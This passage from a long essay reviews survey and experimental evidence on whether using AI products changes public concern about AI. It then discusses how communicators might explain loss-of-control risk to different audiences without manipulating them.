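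Researchers try to deal with this by comparing people who are alike in other ways. Palm and colleagues did so, but they could only adjust for differences they had measured, and they did not measure neuroticism. They also adjusted for beliefs that using AI may itself change, such as whether Silicon Valley should be free to innovate. If using ChatGPT makes people trust Silicon Valley more, this adjustment removes part of the effect they were looking for. The gaps they report could therefore be too large or too small.

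Comparing users with non-users again later doesn't help much, because people move between the groups. Suppose that 40 of 100 users and 60 of 100 non-users are pessimistic about AI, and that 20 of the pessimistic users then stop using it. Now 20 of 80 users are pessimistic (25%), compared with 80 of 120 non-users (67%). The gap has grown from 20 points to 42, although nobody has changed their mind.

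Something similar may have happened in the Annenberg survey. Between the spring and summer of 2026, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the United States rose from 46% to 54% among non-users and fell from 34% to 29% among heavy users. Non-users also grew from 16% to 21% of adults in those four months, so the summer non-users included many people who had been users in the spring. That shift, rather than experience with AI, may explain why the gap widened. The groups are also small enough for chance to explain much of the change.

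### Concern did not fall as use spread

If using AI reassures people, the public should have become calmer as chatbots spread. The best series is in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which reports whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited.

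| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | All adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | 37% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | 38% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | 52% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | 51% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | 50% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 52% |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between 2022 and 2023. Only 18% of Americans had used ChatGPT by July 2023, so using it could explain a 14-point rise only if more than three-quarters of its early users had become mainly concerned. In that year's experiments, using it had the opposite effect. News and conversation are much more plausible explanations, since far more people had heard of ChatGPT than had tried it. Ipsos (2026), which tracks attitudes in 32 other countries, found the same jump between its 2022 and 2023 surveys and little change since.

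Concern about AI stayed level after 2023 while chatbot use rose, by 16 percentage points between 2024 and 2026. This counts against the idea that the public will view AI more favorably once it has tried it, but use could still modestly reassure each new user. Even if use caused the entire 25-point gap in pessimism between non-users and heavy users in the Annenberg survey, which is a generous assumption, a 16-point increase in use would lower pessimism in the population by only 4 points (0.16 × 25). Two years of worrying headlines could easily offset that.

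Although overall concern stayed level between 2023 and 2026, the share who were mainly concerned rose by 13 points among adults under 30, from 42% to 55%, and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Many young adults must have become more worried, because people newly entering the age group can't account for most of the rise. Three of the group's twelve birth years were new in 2026, or about a quarter of the group. If the other three-quarters had stayed at 42%, about 94% of the newcomers would have had to be mainly concerned for the average to reach 55%.

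Young adults are also the heaviest users of chatbots, so familiarity has not been enough to reassure them. They are most likely worried about jobs, since people about to look for their first job have more reason to care about job losses than people close to retirement. Pew Research Center found that the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

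The impressionable-years hypothesis, which holds that young people react more strongly to whatever happens, would explain the pattern differently. It fits the years after 2023 but not the response to ChatGPT's arrival. If young people were unusually sensitive to news about AI, their concern should have risen more than older people's from 2022 to 2023, but it rose by 13 points among the youngest adults and by 16 points in both of the oldest groups.

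Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Someone who saw only the figures through 2025 could have wrongly concluded that people were getting used to AI. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. AI use kept spreading in the meantime. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025.

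Gallup also asked whether AI does various tasks better or worse than people. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who thought it was worse fell by seven points for driving a car and by six for giving financial advice. Americans now rate AI's abilities somewhat higher, but they don't think better of its effects. This fits only loosely with the idea that people draw conclusions from what AI can do as well as from how pleasant it is to use, because the people who changed their minds about driving may not be the ones who became more worried.

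### Worried countries with many users

Comparisons between countries make the idea that familiarity reassures people look even weaker. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of 37 countries in which people who used AI more often generally trusted it more and felt better about it. Yet the United States was one of only three countries, with Egypt and Palestine, where negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones. The Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta also ranked near the top for worry. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West".

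Users can be less worried about AI than non-users within each country, even if countries with more users are more worried overall. In a hypothetical rich country, 80% of people use AI, and 60% of users and 70% of non-users are worried, which makes 62% overall. In a hypothetical poorer country, 30% use AI, and 20% of users and 30% of non-users are worried, which makes 27% overall. Something other than use must explain the gap between the two countries, such as trust in institutions, the news, or what people think they stand to lose.

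Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* has a similar combination of results. Across 25 countries in 2025, people who used the internet less often were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. But the countries where about half of adults were mainly concerned included Brazil and also the United States and Australia, where almost everyone is online.

Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that the biggest unanswered question was whether experience makes people more comfortable with AI or whether people who already trust it are more willing to use it. He also suggested that people who are stressed for other reasons may judge AI more harshly. The measure of use is also crude. When Gallup tested its questions, it found that "daily" users included people who used AI once a day and people who used it many times a day, and that these two groups felt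 very differently about it. The measure also does not distinguish daily users of voice assistants from daily users of chatbots.

Hope and worry can also grow together worldwide. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that the share of people who said AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who said such products make them nervous also rose, to 52%. This is hard to reconcile with any theory that experience simply moves people from fear to comfort.

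### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

Most trend surveys measure views of AI as a whole, so a change in the answers may only mean that people now picture something different. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, avoided much of this problem by asking about particular decisions. They surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in January and February 2022 and 1,488 more in July and August 2023. Both groups read the same explanation of AI, which included examples such as Siri and an instruction to disregard film villains like Skynet. Respondents then judged whether it was acceptable for an AI system to make seven kinds of decision, from spotting fake news to releasing prisoners.

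Averaged over the seven decisions, the share of people who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share who thought only a human should decide rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance stayed fairly stable among people with university degrees but fell among those with less education. Women became less accepting of AI in five of the seven decisions, while men became less accepting only in loan decisions.

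By the second survey, 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT. Acceptance of using AI to set insurance premiums or release prisoners had fallen, although ChatGPT does neither and trying it gave people little reason to change their minds about those uses. Either people applied their impression of chatbots to quite different systems, or a year of news about AI changed their views of anything called AI. The news explanation seems more likely, because Swiss press coverage of AI had increased sharply and more than half of the respondents had never used ChatGPT.

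The two-wave survey by Baumann and colleagues was a repeated cross-section rather than a panel, because each wave had different participants. They asked about ChatGPT only in the second wave. Their published results therefore can't show whether people who took up ChatGPT changed their views more than people who didn't.

### A political divide that products don't explain

Polls by YouGov provide the clearest evidence that something other than products can change opinions about AI catastrophe. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and about 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In November, the figure was 43% (YouGov, 2023).

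In 2023, liberals and conservatives hardly differed in their concern about AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity that year. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives.

For products to explain this, liberals and conservatives would have to have had very different experiences of AI in those three years. They probably didn't. The Annenberg Public Policy Center breaks use down by party, which is close to ideology though not the same:

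| Use of AI in the past month | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost every day | 16% | 17% |
| Many times | 17% | 17% |
| A few times | 26% | 26% |
| Once or twice | 21% | 20% |
| Never | 20% | 19% |

Democrats and Republicans used AI about the same amount, yet 80% of the Democrats and 58% of the Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate it. The two groups may use different products, but a difference in products seems unlikely to produce a gap this large without also changing the amount of use.

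First encounters also can't explain by themselves why liberals changed their minds between 2023 and 2026, because the great majority of adults had already met their first AI product by 2023. First encounters could still matter indirectly if people who started with one product reacted more strongly to later events, but to explain the shift, those people would have to be concentrated on one side of politics.

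Politics is the more likely cause, because people often take their view of an unfamiliar issue from politicians and media they trust, and those sources may have begun to disagree about AI. Some of the change could also come from changes in who calls themselves a liberal, since YouGov's figures don't track the same people over time. The divide extends beyond the risk of extinction. In a September 2026 poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

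In contrast, Travis M., writing for the research organisation Clearer Thinking, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on Americans' overall concern about AI in late 2025. That measure combined 16 issues, and those ranked near the top included misinformation and scams, which can worry people of any party. The partisan divide may be newer and narrower than the 2026 headlines imply, and stronger for extinction than for everyday harms.

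### What panels add

Few panels have followed individuals' views of AI, and they have mostly studied the effects of media.

For *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,216 Dutch adults up to five times during 2023. They also collected 2,056 news articles about ChatGPT and used the newspapers and websites each person said they read to estimate how much of this coverage that person had seen.

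News coverage made people more likely to learn that ChatGPT existed. Among people who hadn't yet heard of it, the researchers' model predicted that 54% of those who saw a lot of coverage would learn of it by the next survey round, compared with 45% of those who saw little. But the coverage had no detectable effect on how much people expected ChatGPT to affect society, or on whether they thought the effect would be good or bad.

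Dutch participants came to expect ChatGPT to have a slightly smaller effect on society, by about a tenth of a standard deviation per round, and a slightly better one. Swiss acceptance of AI decisions fell over an overlapping period, and American concern about AI jumped. The Dutch results may differ because the questions about society began after ChatGPT's release and so missed any initial shock. The questions were also about one product rather than AI in general, and people can come to view a chatbot more favourably while becoming more negative about AI.

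This panel came closer than most to recording a first encounter. In each round, it asked whether people had never heard of ChatGPT, had heard of it but not tried it, had tried it once or a few times, or used it regularly. Anyone who moved from the second answer to the third had first tried it between rounds. Dubèl and colleagues combined the last three answers into one category, awareness of ChatGPT, because their question was about news. Someone could use the same data to compare how expectations changed among people who had just tried ChatGPT and people who still hadn't. The comparison would concern only people's first chatbots and cover only a few months.

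*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) used an earlier American panel, whose first round, in March 2020, included the experiment with pictures of voice assistants and film villains. The researchers tested whether people's habits predicted later changes in their support for AI. Following technology news predicted these changes, but watching science fiction and talking about technology did so only in combination with other habits.

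The two panels measured different things, which may explain why their findings about news seem to conflict. The Dutch study estimated each person's exposure to particular articles about one product, while the American study used people's reports of how closely they followed technology news in general. People who choose to follow such news may also have been growing more favourable to AI anyway.

The Annenberg panel is the most recent and asks about both AI use and regulation. Among the 1,241 people questioned in both rounds of 2026, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3.4 points (interval −0.3 to +7.1). The share who expected AI to harm the country fell by 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. The published tables don't compare changes in people's AI use with changes in their opinions, though the data must allow it.

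None of these panels compared people by the first AI product they had encountered. Pew Research Center may already have better data. Everyone in its 2026 survey belongs to a standing panel that answers questions over several years, so some members probably gave their views of AI both before and after they started using chatbots. In its published trend, Pew treats each year as a separate sample. Tracking those members' answers over time would be a cheap way to find out whether new users become less worried about AI, though it wouldn't show why they started using chatbots.

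### How a decisive study would record first encounters

Researchers who can't randomly assign people's first form of AI could still learn a lot from a panel that starts before its members have knowingly used any AI. In rich countries, such a panel would now have to start with children.

A study would have to record people's first encounter with AI when it happened, because memory is too poor to recover it later. Dubèl and colleagues had to drop participants who said in one round that they had heard of ChatGPT and in a later round that they hadn't. Researchers could send a short questionnaire every month or two asking about any new product, whether the person thought of it as AI, and whether the experience was good. Asking both what people had used and whether they recognized it as AI would settle whether a child who has used face filters for years counts as new to AI.

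Product labels alone would soon go out of date, since many smart speakers now contain chatbots and many chatbots make pictures. It would be better to also record whether the system answered questions, made images, acted on its own, or made a decision about the person. The experiments that described AI as autonomous suggest that what the system did could matter more than whether it was labeled a "chatbot" or an "assistant".

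Researchers would also have to separate the effect of the first form from the effects of age, survey year (period) and birth year (cohort). Those three are hard to separate from each other because any two determine the third. Suppose concern about AI rises by one point a year for everybody. The same figures would appear if the survey year had no effect, but people became one point more worried with each year of age and each new birth year started one point higher than the last. Researchers could not distinguish these two explanations using data on age, period and cohort alone, however much they collected.

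The form of AI people meet first is tied to their birth year, their age at the time and the calendar year. Someone born in 1988 was likely to meet a voice assistant first, in her twenties, in the early 2010s. Someone born in 2016 may meet a chatbot first, as a child, in the mid-2020s. If their opinions differ in 2040, the first product is only one of several possible reasons. The useful comparison is between people born in the same year who first met AI in the same year, but through different products. For example, two neighbouring schools might introduce different tools in the same term. Ideally, the schools would choose their tools for reasons unrelated to the pupils' families or, better still, by lottery.

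A study could separate the effect of order from the effect of form by giving some children a voice assistant for six months and then a chatbot for six months, while giving others the same two products in the opposite order. After a year, both groups would have equal experience of each product, so a difference that lasted well beyond that point would be due to the order. Without the swap, a study could find that children who started with voice assistants hold different views simply because they have spent more time with them.

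Researchers should be careful about comparing only people whose later use of AI is the same. On the hot stove theory, a bad first encounter would have a lasting effect by putting someone off AI, so removing differences in later use would also remove that effect. Researchers need to keep questioning panel members who give up on AI, and to report results both with and without adjusting for later use.

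A survey should also include questions about topics on which a first AI product couldn't plausibly change people's views, such as nuclear power or vaccines. If children who started with chatbots are also calmer about nuclear power, their families probably differed to begin with. The same kind of check revealed selection effects in early research on nanotechnology.

### How many people it would take

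Any lasting effect is probably small. If half of the 0.2 standard deviation fall in the British ChatGPT experiment lasted for years, the difference would be 0.1 standard deviations, or 5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly.

Suppose that a study compares two first forms, with *n* people in each group, and measures differences in standard deviations. The gap between the two group averages then has a standard error of √(2/*n*). By the usual 5% rule, researchers call a gap significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that mark, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. So the study needs

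0.1 = 2.80 × √(2/*n*),

which gives

*n* = 2 × 2.80² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570.

The two groups together therefore need about 3,140 people who are still answering at the end. Detecting a lasting difference of 0.2 standard deviations would require only about 780 people in total, while detecting one of 0.05 would require about 12,600.

Measuring opinions before the first encounter would reduce the number of people required, because researchers could then account for each person's starting opinion. If answers before and after have a correlation of *r*, the required number is multiplied by 1 − *r*². In the Annenberg panel, the correlation for AI's expected effect on the country was 0.64 over four months, which would reduce 1,570 to about 930. The correlation would be weaker over several years, especially for children. If it were 0.4, the required number would be about 1,320.

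Dropouts raise the required sample size again. Annenberg kept 93% of its participants for four months, but only about half of the Dutch researchers' recruits took part in the last round, less than a year later. At the Dutch dropout rate, a study would have to recruit about 3,100 people per group to finish with 1,570. Comparing four groups, one each for filters, assistants, chatbots and workplace software, would take more than 12,000 people. Researchers would also have to wait until the children were old enough to work before they could study workplace software.

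Even a huge sample wouldn't be enough if too few people in it had started with something other than chatbots. The study would need at least 785 of them, however many people had started with chatbots. The most interesting version of the hypothesis, that first forms matter more to teenagers than to adults, would take a larger study to test. If the effect differed between the two age groups by the same 0.1 standard deviations, detecting that would require about 12,600 people remaining at the end, four times as many as the simple comparison.

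A national survey could reach these numbers, since YouGov questioned more than 20,000 Americans about extinction in a single month. It would be harder to find enough people who haven't encountered AI yet.

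## What this means for explaining AI risk to the public

People who explain AI risk to the public can't wait years for such a study before deciding whether someone who knows AI from face filters needs a different explanation from someone who uses a chatbot all day. Good evidence shows that messages can change people's views of AI, at least briefly. Some indirect evidence suggests that the AI people use affects which risks they notice, but there is almost no evidence that a message works better if it starts from a product they know.

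### Which risks users notice

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025. Each participant read about one of 24 situations, most of which involved someone using a made-up chatbot called Waso, for example to write trivia questions or contest a parking ticket. Some participants read only the situation and said what could go wrong. Others also read about a failure and said how likely it was.

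When asked what could go wrong, 28% mentioned poor answers and 27% mentioned made-up information. People rarely mentioned malicious use or companies' misuse of data, although the researchers wrote some of the situations to illustrate those problems. When people explained their opinion of what AI can do, 55% said only good things.

Li and colleagues suggest that people notice the failures they experience themselves. This is plausible, because users can see a false answer but not the text a chatbot was trained on. About 93% of participants had used generative AI, and the few who hadn't were more likely to mention misuse of data. But that could be a selection effect, since people who think AI is built on stolen work have a reason not to use it.

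The questions may also have influenced the answers, since people who imagine a chatbot helping with a small task will naturally think first of it giving a bad answer. Direct experience can't explain all of the participants' views, because the failures they considered most likely were not the ones they mentioned most. Everyone who read about students handing in AI-written essays thought this very likely, and Li and colleagues suggest that people learn about such misuse from the news.

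Everyday use therefore probably directs attention to everyday failures, but the survey can't show how strongly. It also can't show whether users overlook catastrophic risks, because none of its situations involved them.

Reading and discussing stories can help people think of more kinds of AI risk. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types and measured their variety with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more types. The control group scored 2.33, people who only read stories scored 2.93, and people who also discussed them scored 3.70, equivalent to answers spread evenly over about 5, 8 and 13 types. These scores measure the range of harms people thought of, not how worried they were.

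### What written warnings change

The 1,330 Americans Palm and colleagues surveyed about AI in May 2024 were the control group in a larger experiment. Another 877 people read a made-up news article of about 400 words on AI's risks to jobs, health care, public safety and education, and 829 read a similar article on its benefits.

On a seven-point scale, people who read about the risks expected AI's effects on daily life to be 0.80 points worse than the control group did. Those who read about the benefits expected them to be 0.40 points better. Reading about the risks also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points, but reading about the benefits didn't lower it. In the British experiment, by contrast, using ChatGPT reduced support for limits on AI.

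The true effects may be a little smaller than these estimates. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so the groups that read one were probably more attentive. Everyone also answered immediately afterwards. Battiston and colleagues found that a political statement about AI had no remaining effect after a couple of months, so a single article may have no lasting effect.

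*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested warnings about catastrophe with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about existential risk. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

The warnings about existential risk raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Critics fear that such warnings distract people from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and fake news. The table shows how the warnings affected views of those harms, compared with reading nothing.

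| View of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI is capable of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact would be significant (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the critics. It was just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests they had run, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. A communicator can therefore mention extinction without much fear that the audience will stop caring about fake news.

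However, newspapers and governments can be distracted even if individual readers aren't, because ministers have limited time and regulators have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

More detail doesn't necessarily make a warning more effective. In the October 2025 study by Travis M., 200 Americans read a one-sentence definition of each of 16 concerns about AI, and another 203 also read a longer description with examples. Average concern was only 0.14 points higher in the second group on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could be due to chance. But both groups read about all 16 concerns, so the study tested the effect of extra detail, not of warnings in general.

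A warning can also affect what people want from government without changing how they use AI themselves. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* describes an experiment in which some of the 993 participants learned that unrestricted AI tools could weaken children's quantitative skills. This information changed beliefs by 0.43 standard deviations and increased support for collective restrictions, but had virtually no effect on demand for the tools. People explaining AI risk to chatbot users may therefore not need to persuade them to give up their chatbots.

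### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard about the danger of extinction from AI. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

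*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports two surveys of the audience, one before the event and one after. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people matched across both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

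That 20-point rise makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its range. If the median is near the edge of a range, a few changed answers can move it by 20 points. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. 29 people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer.

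People who knew less about the arguments changed their minds more:

| Had heard about the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing. The pattern makes sense, since someone who has already weighed an argument has less reason to change their mind on hearing it again. But the researchers asked about familiarity only after the event. People who found the talk surprising may have decided they hadn't known much beforehand, which would exaggerate the pattern.

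The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Even the newcomers had chosen to spend an evening hearing about extinction, so they may have been more open to the argument than most people. Forty people answered the first survey but could not be matched to the second, and some of them may have left because they weren't convinced.

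Without a control group, it's hard to know how much of the change came from the arguments. Some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the survey was anonymous. Organisers could get better evidence by inviting twice as many people as the room holds, choosing at random who gets a seat, and surveying everyone a month later.

Even then, the result would be weak evidence about first encounters with AI, because Kestin and Soares asked how much people had heard about the arguments, not which AI products they had used. Someone could use AI all day and be new to the arguments, or know them well without ever having opened a chatbot.

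### Do the words and examples matter?

Communicators are often advised not to describe AI as if it were a person. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether this makes a difference. They analysed answers from 815 people in the United States, 718 of whom read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. The articles on language models came in two versions, one saying that nobody fully understands "how they think" and the other that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

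Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible for AI's mistakes, whether humans will lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety tests work and whether it is good for society. Humanlike wording made little difference to their answers. When the researchers combined the data for both types of AI, the results favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other.

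The effect of humanlike wording didn't clearly depend on the type of AI. For four measures, the results favoured no difference in this effect between the two types, and for the other nine they were inconclusive. The results also come from one session of reading, so they don't show what years of humanlike descriptions do.

The remaining 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety tests. Hou and colleagues calculated that the data were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions of AI's effect on society had changed as if they hadn't, which is strong evidence of a change but doesn't measure its size.

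Surprisingly, the result for losing control of AI was inconclusive, although this concern is central to arguments about catastrophe. One possible reason is that participants rated different statements before and after reading, so a real change would have been harder to detect. The questions about safety tests also differed, so that result is less certain than the one for society.

The content of a message therefore seems to matter more than humanlike wording. A good definition may still help people understand AI. In FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the two most effective definitions made people more aware that AI finds patterns in data and less focused on it as a conscious being, though only 21% of participants said their understanding had changed. Communicators discussing loss of control could use such a definition to explain that the danger doesn't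 depend on AI becoming conscious.

The closest test of tailoring a message to a particular form of AI is the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, in which pictures of voice assistants had no effect by themselves. The hopeful and frightening messages didn't significantly change support for AI either, compared with no message. Tailoring would require the pictures to work better on people who owned a smart speaker, but the researchers didn't check whether they did.

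There is more evidence about which subjects people say would move them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each. Of the 18 messages tested, across six themes, those about jobs and children did best and those about existential risk did worst.

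This result supports talking about harms that people can easily imagine, but the study measured which messages people preferred, not whether those messages changed their minds. People may choose a message about jobs because they already agree with it, while a message about extinction could teach them more. Trippenbach and colleagues also found in focus groups that people rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This fits Mutz's finding that people need help connecting personal experience to politics.

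Experiments with Chinese internet users also suggest that people respond strongly to personal harm. In *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance*, a scenario about losing one's own property reduced acceptance of generative AI more than scenarios about social welfare or ethics did. But acceptance of a product is different from support for regulating the company that makes it.

### The same point for three people

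Suppose that a communicator wants to explain the risk of losing control of AI to three people. One knows AI as a photo filter, one uses a helpful chatbot, and one has lost work to AI. All three could hear the same central explanation:

> Companies are building AI that carries out long tasks with little supervision. Nobody has shown how to ensure that people could always correct or stop a system much more capable than they are. If they couldn't, humans might go extinct. Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey, half of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of human power at 5% or more.

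Only the opening would change. The person who uses photo filters might hear:

A face filter changes a photo when you ask it to, and then it stops. Researchers worry about a different kind of AI, one that chooses its own steps toward a goal people give it.

For the chatbot user, the opening could start from a failure that users often notice:

You can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but it is harder to ignore a mistake by an AI that sends emails, moves money and changes software by itself.

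The person who has lost work might hear:

> You have seen a company start using AI without asking the people it would affect. Losing control of AI would mean that even the company couldn't stop its own system, which is a different problem from losing work.

The table shows how much evidence there is for each choice.

| Choice | Closest evidence | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State the danger directly | Warnings made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe | Good evidence for a short-term effect |
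| Mention extinction as well as present harms | Three experiments found no consistent distraction | Fairly good evidence for individuals |
| Stress that AI can act by itself | Descriptions of autonomous AI made AI seem more threatening | Some evidence for worry, none for regulation |
| Start with a filter or a chatbot | Pictures of voice assistants had no effect by themselves | Guess |
| Start with lost work | People found messages about jobs compelling | Guess for loss of control |
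| Give an expert estimate and admit disagreement | No direct test | Guess about the effect, but accurate |

The opening about filters is based on the assumption that people who know AI as a toy don't take it seriously, which nobody has properly tested. The opening about lost work could backfire if it makes listeners think about protecting jobs and ignore the rest. No experiment appears to have directly compared whether the expert estimate or people's own experience influences them more. The answer could also depend on politics, because liberals and conservatives now disagree about extinction risk.

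A good test of tailoring would show each opening to people from all three groups. If tailoring works, people should respond more to the opening written for their group than to the others. The chatbot opening might persuade everyone equally, so its success with chatbot users alone wouldn't show that tailoring works. If a matching opening added only 0.1 standard deviations to the message's effect, this test would need as many people as the simplest study of first encounters.

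Until someone runs that test, communicators should put most of their effort into the central explanation. They should also open with an example the audience recognises, which will make the explanation easier to follow, though there is little reason to expect it to be more persuasive. It is easy to guess wrong about what an audience knows, because a 70-year-old may use a chatbot every day and one person can belong to all three groups. Asking people which AI they use is easier and more reliable than guessing from their age.

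### When tailoring becomes manipulation

A communicator who knows what each audience fears could use those fears to win support for a different goal. Trippenbach and colleagues, most of whom work for organisations that campaign or advise on policy, come close to recommending this. They think AI could cause human extinction, but they suggest talking about jobs and children to build demand for regulation, because messages about extinction do badly. A parent who signs a petition about chatbots and children might not know that the organisers are mainly worried about extinction.

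They also recommend vivid stories of present harms "regardless of how common they may be", shortly after explaining that such stories make people overestimate how common those harms are. A message that relies on that overestimate doesn't inform people, even if every story is true.

A defender of tailored messages could reply that every explanation has to start with something the listener knows. A doctor who explains the same operation differently to a nurse and a builder isn't manipulating either. Some policies, such as independent safety tests, could also reduce both everyday harms and the risk of catastrophe, so a campaign can honestly argue for them on both grounds, as long as it states both.

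This reply is convincing when the examples change but the claims and the stated uncertainty stay the same. One practical check is whether the communicator would be happy for each audience to read the versions written for the others. The three openings above should pass, though the one about lost work is the most doubtful because it uses anger about one problem to draw attention to another. For that reason, it includes a plain statement that the two problems are different.

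However, a message can make consistent claims and still be unfair. Palm and colleagues used two articles that covered the same subjects, one stressing benefits and the other risks, and the articles moved opinion in opposite directions. A communicator could do the same using only true statements. In the European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele on the challenges of science communication* (2026), Scheufele argues that scientists should explain how they produce, test and revise their findings instead of stressing how certain each one is. For AI risk, that would mean saying which claims come from experiments and which are forecasts or arguments. The case for catastrophe depends heavily on arguments about systems that don't exist yet, so an honest message will often sound less certain than a campaigner would like.

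Even if communicators say nothing, people's first experiences with AI will shape their views. A helpful chatbot can make AI seem less of a threat to humanity without showing that anyone could control a far more capable system. Communicators can point this out to chatbot users without being manipulative, as long as they also tell people who have lost work to AI that their experience is equally weak evidence of a coming catastrophe.
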